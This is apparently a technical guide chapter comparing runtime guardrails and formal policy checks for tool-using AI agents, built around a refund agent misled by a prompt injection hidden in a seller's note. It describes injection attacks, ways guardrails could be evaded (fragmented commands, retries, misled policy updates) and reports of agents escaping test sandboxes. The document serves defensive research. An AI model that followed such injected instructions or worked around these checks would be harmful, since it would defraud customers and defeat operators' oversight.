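Checks on form can catch only mistakes of form, and capable models make fairly few of those. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 580 scenarios covering areas such as customer service, email and finance. The best combination of model and framework, Claude Opus 4.5 on the Vectara platform, got only 74.8% right. The paper sorts the failures into five types. The last column gives each type's share of failures for Claude Opus 4.5 on LlamaIndex, another agent framework.

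| Failure | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looking for free slots when the task needs a check for conflicts | 15.3% |
| Invalid or missing arguments | Giving a date in the wrong format | 15.4% |
| Missing call | Creating an event without checking for conflicts | 45.8% |
| Repeated call | Calling the same unsuitable tool again and hoping for a different result | 22.3% |
| Wrong order | Cancelling an order before checking whether it is eligible | 1.2% |

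A schema check could catch at most the failures in the second row, which made up 4.5% to 16.6% of failures across all models and frameworks. In practice it would catch fewer, because a wrongly formatted date still passes as a string unless the schema specifies the format. An allowlist wouldn't help with the first row, because the wrong tool is usually one the developer declared. The share for wrong order may also look low because an agent that skips the eligibility check altogether is counted under missing calls.

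A short allowlist may also improve an agent's score. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.2% in scenarios with one available tool and 62.3% in those with seven, though scenarios with more tools may be harder for other reasons.

Naik and colleagues then built three guardrails that examine each proposed call before it runs:

1. **Argument validation** checks the call against the schema and also checks whether the arguments make sense in context.
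2. **Tool coverage** looks for a required tool that the agent has skipped.
3. **Relevance and cost** looks for redundant or irrelevant calls.

If any of them finds a problem, the agent receives their combined feedback (for example, that a required user ID is missing) and revises its plan. If the problem remains after two retries, the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

The paper calls these guardrails "rule-based", but all three are language model judges with fairly specific instructions. They run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which receives the conversation, the available tools and the proposed calls. We can therefore infer little from the results about how well a schema check in ordinary code would work. Three model calls before each tool step also cost far more than such a check.

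The guardrails raised every model's overall score, by between 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Safety instructions in the system prompt did worse than the guardrails for every model and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score. With Claude Opus 4.5 on LlamaIndex, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and caused failures in 2 of the 429 scenarios the agent had passed without them. This is a net gain of 28 scenarios out of 580, or just under five points.

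This is decent evidence that returning an explanation works better than only refusing a faulty call, although Naik and colleagues didn't test the guardrails without feedback. Some of the 30 recoveries may also be luck, because an agent can succeed on a second attempt without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the guardrails and scored the results, so any weakness it has could affect all three. Its scores agreed with human judgement in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

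The benchmark measures competence more than security. Only 182 scenarios have adversarial changes, and most kinds of change imitate ordinary faults, such as error messages or incomplete data. Prompt injection is one of five kinds, and the reported gains include no separate figure for it, so a shop can't infer from them how often these guardrails would stop the seller.

### Where the check runs

The same check can run in the agent's own process, at a gateway between agents and their tools, or in the environment where the agent operates, but it applies only to the actions that the system routes through it.

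OpenAI's tool guardrails and those of Naik and colleagues run inside the agent's program, where context is easiest to get because the program already holds the conversation, the tool definitions and the proposed call. But every team has to install the check in every agent. If the marketplace later builds a second agent that can issue refunds, somebody has to remember to add the check there too.

A gateway lets administrators define rails once and apply them to tool calls from different agents. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes connecting NVIDIA's toolkit to a gateway for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools). Applications can also send a tool's arguments or results to a separate checking endpoint, which returns a verdict without generating a reply. Red Hat suggests checking separately for developers who need tool calling,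 because the toolkit's ordinary chat endpoint may modify or drop parts of a request.

A separate checking service needs to report clearly when it hasn't checked anything. According to NVIDIA, a similar endpoint on its own server could return a passing result before version 0.24.0 when the requested rails couldn't run on the messages it received. The endpoint now returns an error.

Checks in the operating environment work at a lower level. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime, runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated space with limited access to the machine and the network. NVIDIA compares the sandbox to a browser tab that keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. OpenShell was part of the Open Agent Safety Platform that NVIDIA (2026) presented in September, after several AI laboratories reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. NVIDIA considers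 guardrails inside a coding agent useful, but argues that agents also need security controls independent of the agent, because a compromised agent cannot override limits that its environment enforces.

Administrators write OpenShell's rules in a policy file. NVIDIA lists four areas that the file controls:

- **Files.** The agent can read and write only in the folders that the policy names. This part is fixed when the sandbox starts.
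- **Network.** The agent can connect only to approved destinations. Administrators can change these rules while it runs.
- **Processes.** The agent runs without administrator rights, and the operating system's kernel refuses dangerous requests.
- **Credentials.** The agent holds a placeholder instead of a real password or key, and OpenShell substitutes the real one only for approved destinations.

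NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* shows that the network rules can depend on the destination, the program making the request, and the method and path of a web request. An agent could therefore be allowed to read from a service but not write to it.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports on a test in which NVIDIA had other agents try to get write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their proposals and mistakenly approved one, a malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no writes reached the repository. The test is a good example of a formal check catching a model's mistake, but it lasted only about nine hours in total, and NVIDIA ran it on its own product.

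Ali Golshan, a senior director of product at NVIDIA, told IT Brew that the aim is to let an organization "draw a deterministic line" that the agent cannot reason its way around (*Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?*). Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, also told IT Brew that the work was needed but would not solve the problem alone, and that he expected companies to find it laborious to set up. The Indian Express' *Amid calls for ‘pacing,’ a new Nvidia safety tool* (2026) notes that the platform limits what an agent can do but doesn't by itself prevent the model from making mistakes.

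Ana's refund shows the difference. OpenShell could block the agent's access to the shop's payroll files and to unapproved servers, and could hide the payment system's key from it. But the agent needs permission to send refund requests, and honest and fraudulent requests come from the same program and go to the same address by the same method. Rules on those properties allow both, because the stranger's card number appears only in the request body.

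## Rules about argument values and who writes them

A schema check treats the stranger's gift card like any other string. A rule on argument values can compare the string with the payment method on Ana's order and block the refund if they differ.

### Least privilege

These rules apply an old principle of computer security called least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions it needs for its job. An agent's job is the user's present task, so it should be able to make only the tool calls that the task requires. Ana's task requires looking up order 1001, issuing one refund of up to $80 to her credit card, and perhaps emailing her, so the agent shouldn't be able to refund anyone else's order.

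*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) explains why a fixed list of permissions rarely achieves this. Sending an email is legitimate if the user asked for one, but if the user only wanted a summary of their inbox, the same tool could leak the inbox's contents. The right permissions also depend on what the agent finds during the task. For example, Ana's agent has to look up her order to find out which card she used.

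### A rule for Ana's refund

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a call to a particular tool. The check is a set of conditions, called predicates, that ordinary code evaluates as true or false. The enforcement is what happens if they are all true. In the paper's example, an agent is about to transfer money, the predicate is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user to confirm.

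Ana's marketplace could write these two rules:

```
rule @refund_destination
trigger issue_refund
check
  destination_differs_from_payment_method
enforce
  stop
end

rule @refund_amount
trigger issue_refund
check
  amount_exceeds_order_total
enforce
  stop
end
```

The shop needs two rules because AgentSpec enforces a rule only when all its predicates are true. A single rule with both predicates would stop only refunds that were both misdirected and too large, so it would not stop the seller's attack, which uses the correct amount.

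A developer writes each predicate as a short function. In simplified form, the first might be:

```
def destination_differs_from_payment_method(call):
    order = shop_database.get_order(call["order_id"])
    return call["destination"] != order.payment_method
```

The function gets the payment method directly from the shop's database, so it works even if the seller's note has misled the model.

| Call to `issue_refund` | Result |
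|---|---|
| Order 1001, $80, `credit_card_4417` | Both predicates are false, so the refund runs. |
| Order 1001, $80, `gift_card_9025` | The first rule stops the fraud. |
| Order 1001, $8,000, `credit_card_4417` | The second rule stops the overpayment. |

Stopping the agent also leaves Ana without her refund for now. AgentSpec has a milder enforcement option, `llm_self_examine`, which reports the broken rule to the model and lets it plan again. The model could then retry with Ana's own card, and the rules would check the new call too.

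The two rules would still allow a refund of only $20. They would also allow two refunds of $80 each, because catching the second requires a rule that checks earlier steps. In another respect they are stricter than the shop's policy, which permits refunds to an existing gift card. AgentSpec allows any call that no rule matches, so if the shop added a tool for issuing store credit, these rules wouldn't cover it.

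### Progent

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, blocks every call that no rule allows. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare an argument with a fixed value, look for it in a list or match it against a text pattern. When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool first and then the allow rules. By default, a blocked call returns an error message that explains the reason and repeats the user's task, so the agent can continue.

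A tight policy for Ana's refund would look roughly like this:

```
allow get_order     when order_id = 1001
allow issue_refund  when order_id = 1001
                     and amount <= 80
                     and destination = "credit_card_4417"
```

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool definitions, before any outside text arrives. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need updating. It doesn't receive the tool result at this stage, so an injection in that result can't influence the decision. If an update seems necessary, the model receives the result and proposes a new policy.

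An attacker may have influenced that proposal, so Progent compares it with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a *narrowing* when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that P′ allows no call that P would have blocked. Any other change is an *expansion*. An SMT solver, a program that can decide whether a logical formula holds for every possible value, makes the comparison for each tool. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but expansions need approval. The developer can leave that decision to a person, set rules for particular tools, or have Progent accept or refuse every expansion. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

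This property doesn't ensure that the policy narrows correctly. Suppose the first policy allows any refund on order 1001, because Ana's message doesn't mention her card. After the lookup, the model should narrow the destination to `credit_card_4417`. If the seller's note misleads the model, it might choose `gift_card_9025` instead. The solver would accept this change because it also narrows the policy. Progent would then allow the fraudulent refund and block the legitimate one. A first policy with no refund permission would be safer, since adding that permission requires approval.

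The marketplace could prevent this with a generic policy, Shi and colleagues' term for fixed rules that Progent applies before the ones the model writes. When Ana opens the chat from her order page, the shop's software could add a rule forbidding refunds above $80 or to any destination other than her card. The software would have to fill in those values because Progent's conditions can't query a database. It should use a forbid rule rather than an allow rule, because an explicit allow in the generic policy would override any tighter rule from the model.

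### Progent's results

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had it accept every update that expanded the policy, to imitate a careless user. Most of the reduction came from the first policy, since the rate was 2.5% with updates switched off. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, but this reviewer knew not to grant unrestricted payments. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person wouldn't have to approve many.

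Shi and colleagues present success on benign tasks only in charts. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), whose paper *NOMOS* describes a competing system, write that an earlier version of *Progent* reported 76.3%, compared with 79.4% without a defence. This loss of 3.1 percentage points is small given the large reduction in attacks.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, such as text that steers an agent towards one of several valid hotels. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks of this kind from their AgentDojo test.

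### Writing rules by hand or with a model

Hand-written rules can draw on knowledge that a user's request doesn't contain, such as which database field holds the original payment method. One rule can also cover many cases. In a test with household robots, Wang and colleagues used 12 rules for 250 risky tasks. With the rules on, the robots completed none of these tasks, and their success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But somebody has to anticipate each kind of risk and keep the rules up to date.

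Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from descriptions of the risks and a few examples. Its rules for a coding agent caught 87% of risky cases that weren't among its examples. Some of the model's rules were too narrow. One meant to protect critical configuration files covered only the files named in the examples. Other rules were too broad. When asked to prevent a robot from pouring unsafely, the model banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

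Newer models probably write better rules, but a user's request may still lack the information a rule needs. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with Gemma-4-26B-A4B as both agent and policy writer. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. All 16 attacks that still succeeded were on tasks where the user hadn't named the recipient's account, such as paying a bill stored in a file. Four of them were on refund tasks, where the correct recipient appeared only in the transaction history. Ana's request has the same problem, because she never mentions her card.

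### NOMOS: from written policy to gate

A company's written policy often covers details that the customer leaves out. NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues developed at the company Corners, compiles such a policy into rules before the agent starts. The resulting gate makes each decision in about three microseconds, without calling a model.

The compiler works in four passes:

1. **Parse.** Ordinary code divides the policy into clauses.
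2. **Extract.** A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can state only when to block a call, and it must choose the condition from a fixed list. The compiler runs this pass five times and keeps only rules that a majority of the runs produce.
3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks the proposed rules against the tool definitions, and repairs or rejects faulty ones.
4. **Materialize.** The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

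For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` when the reservation is in basic economy. People still have to prepare the list of conditions for each domain and the code that evaluates them.

At run time, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. The model's claim that Ana has agreed to something doesn't count as evidence. When a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through (fails open), while a precondition blocks it (fails closed). The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

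### What static verification proves

The third pass is a form of static verification, which examines the rules without running the agent. It caught a mistake in a rule derived from the retail policy, which requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model had written a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no customer could have been authenticated. NOMOS removed those two tools from the rule.

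The pass also caught a rule that required user confirmation before read-only lookups, and rules that relied on arguments their tools don't have. In total, it repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 proposed retail rules. After merging duplicates and dropping minority proposals, the compiler kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate test with all the checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked.

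If a rule passes these checks, its tools exist and accept the arguments it reads, and it doesn't block the tools needed to satisfy it. But two rules that pass can still block each other's required tools, and a rule can still differ in meaning from its source clause. The basic economy rule, for instance, also blocked upgrades to a better cabin on the same flights, which the policy permits.

They also don't show that every clause has a rule. The retail policy in τ²-Bench limits where a refund may go, but none of the five compiled rules checks the destination. If Ana's marketplace used these rules, the gate could let the seller's fraud through once she had confirmed her refund. People can also miss a clause when they write rules by hand. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, which initially missed a refund to a card that was neither the original payment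 method nor a gift card. They found the error in an audit and added a rule for it.

NOMOS can also replay its rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without the gate completed its task. One replay exposed a telecom rule that reversed the policy. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. It would have refused 47 of 49 such requests in successful conversations. Replay can expose a rule that blocks too much, but it can't detect a policy clause for which the compiler wrote no rule.

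### NOMOS's results

On τ²-Bench, with Gemma as the agent, the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. These figures cover only the clauses in the hand-written rules. They also assume that each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without the gate drop to 36.8% for airline and 13.6% for retail, and the gate still reduces them considerably.

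With the gate, the agent completed 34.4% of airline tasks in all four attempts, compared with 21.2% without it. Retail success didn't change significantly. The compiled rules worked at least as well as the 16 hand-written ones for airline tasks, of which the agent completed 47.6% on a single attempt with compiled rules and 42.8% with hand-written ones. The test had only 50 tasks, so it doesn't show that compiling is generally better, but it suggests that a company could start from compiled rules and have a person add missing clauses.

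The results on AgentDojo show the cost of strict rules:

| AgentDojo suite | Attack success rate without gate | Attack success rate with gate | Benign success without gate | Benign success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The main rules in these suites restrict actions to targets that the user has named, such as a payee or a web address. The banking rules also permit payees from the account's transaction history. Banking requests usually involve these payees, so the gate blocks few legitimate requests. In Slack, the agent often has to open a link or message a channel that it has only read about, and the gate blocks these targets along with an attacker's. The Slack agent completes only 14% of its tasks, which is too few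 to be useful even if the agent is secure.

The gate did better than Progent on the banking tasks, where Progent's benign success was 62.5%, though the difference could be chance. The comparison also somewhat favours NOMOS. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own and revised the banking one after it blocked legitimate tasks. Injections still had some effect, despite the zero in the table. In 8 of the 288 banking cases, the agent made a payment that the injection had asked for, but sent it to someone already in the transaction history.

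Corners has not released the compiler or the gate. Yu and colleagues have published the rules and the hand-written checker, so outsiders can inspect what the gate enforced, but they can't compile a policy themselves.

### VeriGuard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, aim for a stronger proof. A language model writes the policy as a program, along with formal conditions that the program must satisfy. A verifier then tries to prove the statement

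{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold before program p runs, the conditions C_post will hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model receives a counterexample or error trace and revises its work.

For Ana's marketplace, the program might be a function that takes the refund's destination and amount, the original payment method and the order total. The verifier could prove that the function never approves a refund to anything other than the original payment method, which is more than NOMOS proves about its rules.

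VeriGuard's weak point is that it uses a language model at run time to extract the function's inputs from the agent's data, which may be unstructured. If the seller's note leads this model to extract `gift_card_9025` as Ana's original payment method, the function receives the same card as both the destination and the original payment method. It then approves the refund to the stranger, even though the proof remains valid. NOMOS avoids this by having ordinary code read the facts, which requires preparing that code for each domain.

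The proof also depends on the formal conditions being right. A model writes both the program and the conditions, so it could misread the policy the same way in both. VeriGuard tries to catch such errors by asking the user about ambiguities. If nobody is available to answer, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.

### Tools that take a program as an argument

The refund rules work because `issue_refund` has a separate argument for the destination. If the agent instead had a `run_sql(query)` tool, which runs any command on the shop's database, the card number would be inside the query. Checking it would require working out what the query does. Tools that run shell commands or Python code pose the same problem.

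AgentSpec's rules for Python check source code for suspicious features, such as a command that deletes files or a web address outside an approved list. Wang and colleagues tested 25 hand-written rules on a coding agent that received risky instructions. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run. Most of the 89 they missed were harmless, because the agent hadn't included the flaw it was asked for. Manual inspection found that 58 of the flagged programs were also harmless. These results are decent, but the agent wasn't trying to evade the rules. An attacker could get the agent to assemble the delete command from fragments, or to delete the files in some other way.

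Rules about operations can also miss failures that can't be recognized from a specific command. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used AgentSpec as a baseline with three rules, covering file deletion, data sent out by web request and access to system files. The test included failures in which agents rewrote their goals or did unrequested work, which such rules weren't designed to detect.

Rules are even harder to write for browsers that the agent controls by clicking on the screen, because the argument may be just a position. Progent doesn't support such tools. Shi and colleagues suggest that a future policy could confine clicks to one region of the screen, but checking a click would also require knowing which button was there.

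The simplest solution for a refund agent is to provide `issue_refund` and leave out `run_sql`. If the agent needs to query the database, the shop can give it a read-only account, so the database rejects any change regardless of how the model writes the query.

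## Rules that depend on earlier steps and on the current state

A refund of $80 on order 1001 to Ana's own credit card can be the wrong call even though it satisfies both of the marketplace's rules on argument values. If Ana has only asked how refunds work, the agent would be returning money without her agreement. If the agent sent the same refund a minute ago, the shop would pay twice. The call is also wrong if nobody has confirmed that the customer is Ana, or if the shop has cancelled the order in the meantime.

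Identity, consent and earlier payments are part of the conversation's history, while the order's status is part of the shop's current state, which can change without any action by the agent. A rule on a single call can cover these facts if a developer writes code to look them up. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) acknowledges this but argues for a reusable language of temporal rules, which state what must have happened before a call, so that developers don't have to write new bookkeeping code for every application.

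One way to write such a rule is as a pattern of permitted calls. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google in which a language model writes a pattern for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. For Ana's refund, the pattern might be:

```
get_order(order_id=1001)@order
  . issue_refund(order_id=1001,
                 amount=PREDICATE(within_order_total),
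                 destination=PREDICATE(matches_payment_method))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@order` saves the lookup result so that the two predicates can compare the refund with it. A second refund would fail because the pattern contains only one. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks, even assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as tool allowlists did.

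Sapien suits a personal assistant, whose permissions depend on each request. A shop needs a policy that applies to every conversation, because it has standing rules that aren't in Ana's request, such as getting her explicit agreement first.

### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a small language for writing temporal constraints on tool calls. `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order.

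Suppose the marketplace adds a tool that finds a customer's account by email address. This rule would require the agent to identify the order's owner before paying a refund:

```
before(
  issue_refund(order_id=o1, amount=.*, destination=.*), True,
  lookup:find_customer(email=.*),
  state(order_belongs_to(o1)) == output(lookup)
)
```

Here `output(lookup)` is the account that the earlier search found, and `state(...)` reads the shop's current records. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic. In simplified form:

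∀t [refund(t) → ∃t′ < t such that owner_found(t′)]

Whenever the agent pays a refund, it must have found the order's owner at an earlier time.

Before each call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record of the run and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the policy. This matters for `After` rules, such as a shop's requirement to email a receipt after every refund. Right after the refund, the policy isn't yet satisfied, but the agent can still satisfy it, so Agent-C allows the refund. It reports an error if the agent tries to finish without sending the receipt.

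Most execution rails wait until the model has written a complete response. With an open-weight model, Agent-C works during generation:

1. The model generates the tool name.
2. It generates the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and has the model try again.
3. Once the call is complete, the solver checks it against the policy and the history.
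4. If the check fails, Agent-C goes back to the tool name and samples again, with a penalty that discourages the same violation.

If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C puts an error message in the prompt and executes nothing. With closed models such as GPT-5, Agent-C can't access the token probabilities it needs for steps 2 and 4, so it checks the complete call and prompts the model again if the check fails. Checking during generation saves tokens and also seems to help the agent complete tasks. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, the success rate was 42.1% with backtracking and 36.5% with repeated prompting.

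Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench. They also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which a dishonest customer asks for something the policy forbids. The table shows the retail results. Success counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy, and harm is the share of dishonest customers who got what they wanted.

| Agent model | Runs within policy, no guard | Success, no guard | Success, Agent-C | Harm, no guard | Harm, Agent-C |
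|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 13.7% | 0% |

With Agent-C, every run stayed within the policy. Success didn't fall either, which is more informative because the design should guarantee compliance. Part of the gain in success comes from the scoring, which gives an unguarded agent no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule. Qwen3-32B took longer with Agent-C, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task compared with 333 without a guard.

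Agent-C's treatment of consent is weaker. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed, but the published rules don't check whether the customer really did. In their cancellation example, the record contains only the action's name and the order number. A similar rule for refunds would accept Ana's agreement to a refund on her credit card as agreement to a refund on the stranger's gift card. A model influenced by the seller's note could also record an agreement that Ana never gave.

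### LEANGUARD's permits, requirements and forbids

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) handles consent more carefully. It checks every proposed call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language also used to check mathematical proofs. In the paper's opening example, which is nearly the same as Ana's case, a retail agent follows an instruction in a tool result and tries to charge the price difference for an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the card isn't on her account.

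The model makes an ordinary tool call and never writes Lean code. Trusted software called an adapter gathers the facts from the shop's database and a log of earlier events. Text inside a tool result doesn't count as evidence, so the seller gains nothing by writing "the customer has already approved this" in the note.

A policy contains three kinds of rule:

- **A permit** puts an action in an authorized class. LEANGUARD denies any call that no permit covers.
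- **A requirement** adds a condition that the call must also meet.
- **A forbid** blocks the call whenever it applies, even if a permit covers it.

Rules can refer to the past through three operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Possible use in Ana's refund |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | The condition held at the preceding relevant event. | The last event on this order was a lookup. |
| ONCE | A matching event occurred earlier. | Ana signed in during this conversation. |
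| SINCE | A condition has held continuously since an earlier event. | Ana has stayed signed in since the agent looked up her order. |

A developer can limit each operator to a period of time, or to events that involve the same person, conversation or resource. Without such a limit, a lookup of somebody else's order could satisfy the PREVIOUS rule in the table.

LEANGUARD combines the rules in one formula. For the permits *p*, requirements *r* and forbids *f* that apply to a call in context *c*,

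allow ⇔ (⋁ p(c)) ∧ (⋀ r(c)) ∧ (⋀ ¬f(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c).

At least one permit must hold, every requirement must hold, no forbid may hold, and the evaluation must finish without an error.

Ana's marketplace could write these six rules:

- **P:** The agent may use `issue_refund`.
- **R1:** The customer signed in earlier in this conversation (ONCE) and owns the order.
- **R2:** The agent has not already sent a refund for this order (the negation of ONCE).
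- **R3:** The destination is the original payment method or a gift card on the customer's account.
- **R4:** The customer has confirmed this exact refund, and the confirmation is still unused.
- **F:** The order is under investigation for fraud.

The formula then becomes P ∧ R1 ∧ R2 ∧ R3 ∧ R4 ∧ ¬F ∧ ErrorFree. In every row below, the call is for $80 on order 1001, Ana has signed in, and P and R1 are true.

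| Situation | R2 | R3 | R4 | F | Error-free? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's card, before she agrees | True | True | False | False | Yes | Deny |
| Ana's card, after she agrees | True | True | True | False | Yes | Allow |
| Stranger's card, after Ana agrees to her own | True | False | False | False | Yes | Deny |
| Ana's card again, after the first refund | False | True | False | False | Yes | Deny |
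| Ana's card, after she agrees, with the fraud records offline | True | True | True | Unknown | No | Deny |

The last row shows why the formula needs ErrorFree. Carelessly written code might treat a missing fraud record as "not under investigation" and pay the refund, but LEANGUARD fails closed and blocks it.

Sankar and colleagues proved that this decision procedure agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean, for every possible history. Lean checks the proof when the developer builds the policy, so the check doesn't delay any calls. Their policies for the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the policies, and people reviewed and corrected them.

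### Confirmation of one exact refund

LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to a single proposal. The harness builds the proposal from the action, its arguments, the order, the details on Ana's screen and a fingerprint of the relevant database records. If the model later changes the destination, the confirmation no longer matches. If an employee changes the order after Ana agrees and this alters the fingerprint, Ana has to agree again. Each confirmation works only once, and Ana can withdraw it.

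The log helps prevent duplicate payments. LEANGUARD records that a refund is on its way before running the tool. If the payment service then times out, nobody knows whether the money has gone, and an ordinary agent might try again. LEANGUARD keeps the refund marked as sent and blocks the retry. But if the payment did fail, someone has to find that out before Ana can get her money.

### Five categories of forbidden call

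Sankar and colleagues sorted the calls that LEANGUARD stopped into five categories. The calls came from agents built on five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, which were run on τ²-Bench and on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in areas such as telecoms, finance and medicine. The DTap column covers attacks in six areas and excludes medicine, where the guard distorted the counts by blocking patient registration.

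| Category | Example | Stopped on τ²-Bench | Stopped in DTap attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | Using an unknown tool or leaving out a field | 551 | 14,207 |
| State incompatibility | Cancelling a flight that has already left | 157 | 949 |
| Temporal incompatibility | Cancelling a flight before looking it up | 411 | 2,545 |
| Authorization failure | Changing an order without the customer's consent | 572 | 14,688 |
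| Policy prohibition | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 | 1,254 |
| All stopped calls | | 1,702 | 24,461 |

The categories add up to more than the totals because one call can break several rules. On τ²-Bench, 338 of the authorization failures were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. A schema check or an allowlist could have caught most of the invalid invocations, but not these unconfirmed changes.

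In the DTap attacks, 13% of the stopped calls used tools whose effects LEANGUARD could not model. Across all the DTap runs, general shell commands were the largest group of such calls. Others included stock orders with no stated price, where the adapter couldn't work out how much the agent would spend. LEANGUARD blocks all these calls, including harmless ones. Formal rules don't solve the problem of tools like `run_sql`, but they make the agent fail safely.

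### Protection and its cost

On τ²-Bench, the unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The true number is probably higher, because replaying the logs can't show whether a customer had consented. With LEANGUARD, the agents executed none, but as with Agent-C, this follows from the design, because the policy that blocks the calls is also used to count the violations.

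Task success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% when LEANGUARD only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also explained the refusals. The drop with explanations could be due to chance. But even with explanations, success on retail tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while airline and telecom scores rose slightly. The retail figure is therefore more relevant to a shop than the average. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls, which may account for some of the retail loss.

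In a separate measurement, a language model judge found policy violations in 9.7% of unguarded conversations and 6.5% of those with LEANGUARD and explanations. Some of the remaining cases were real violations that the Lean policy had no rule for, such as transferring a customer to a human too early. In others, the judge was wrong because it did not account for facts that LEANGUARD had checked. For instance, it flagged an agent for turning on roaming for customers whose phones were abroad.

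The DTap results look much better for security and much worse for usefulness:

| DTap measure | No guard | LEANGUARD with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack success | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attack success | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Benign success | 53.1% | 12.5% |

In these tests, the agents could read the customer's records and public data but not change anything. Much of the protection therefore came from blocking useful actions, including every legitimate booking, trade and refund. Benign success fell to zero in travel, finance and law. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, it stayed at about 75% while direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This is good evidence that these restrictions work for read-only agents. The DTap figures don't show how many attacks would succeed against an agent with permission to pay refunds.

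These rates also leave out runs that the benchmark couldn't score, about 10% without the guard and 14% with it. LEANGUARD allowed no state-changing calls in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a request for a customer's card details, and a check on tool calls can't prevent that.

### Recovery after a denial

Suppose the model follows the seller's note and LEANGUARD blocks the refund. If the agent receives only a notice that the call did not run, it may repeat the call or give up. With feedback, it also receives the names of the failed rules and a plain-language hint, for example that the refund must go to a payment method on Ana's account. LEANGUARD checks every retry in full, so the agent can't get a blocked call through by retrying, whereas with PolicyGuide it could.

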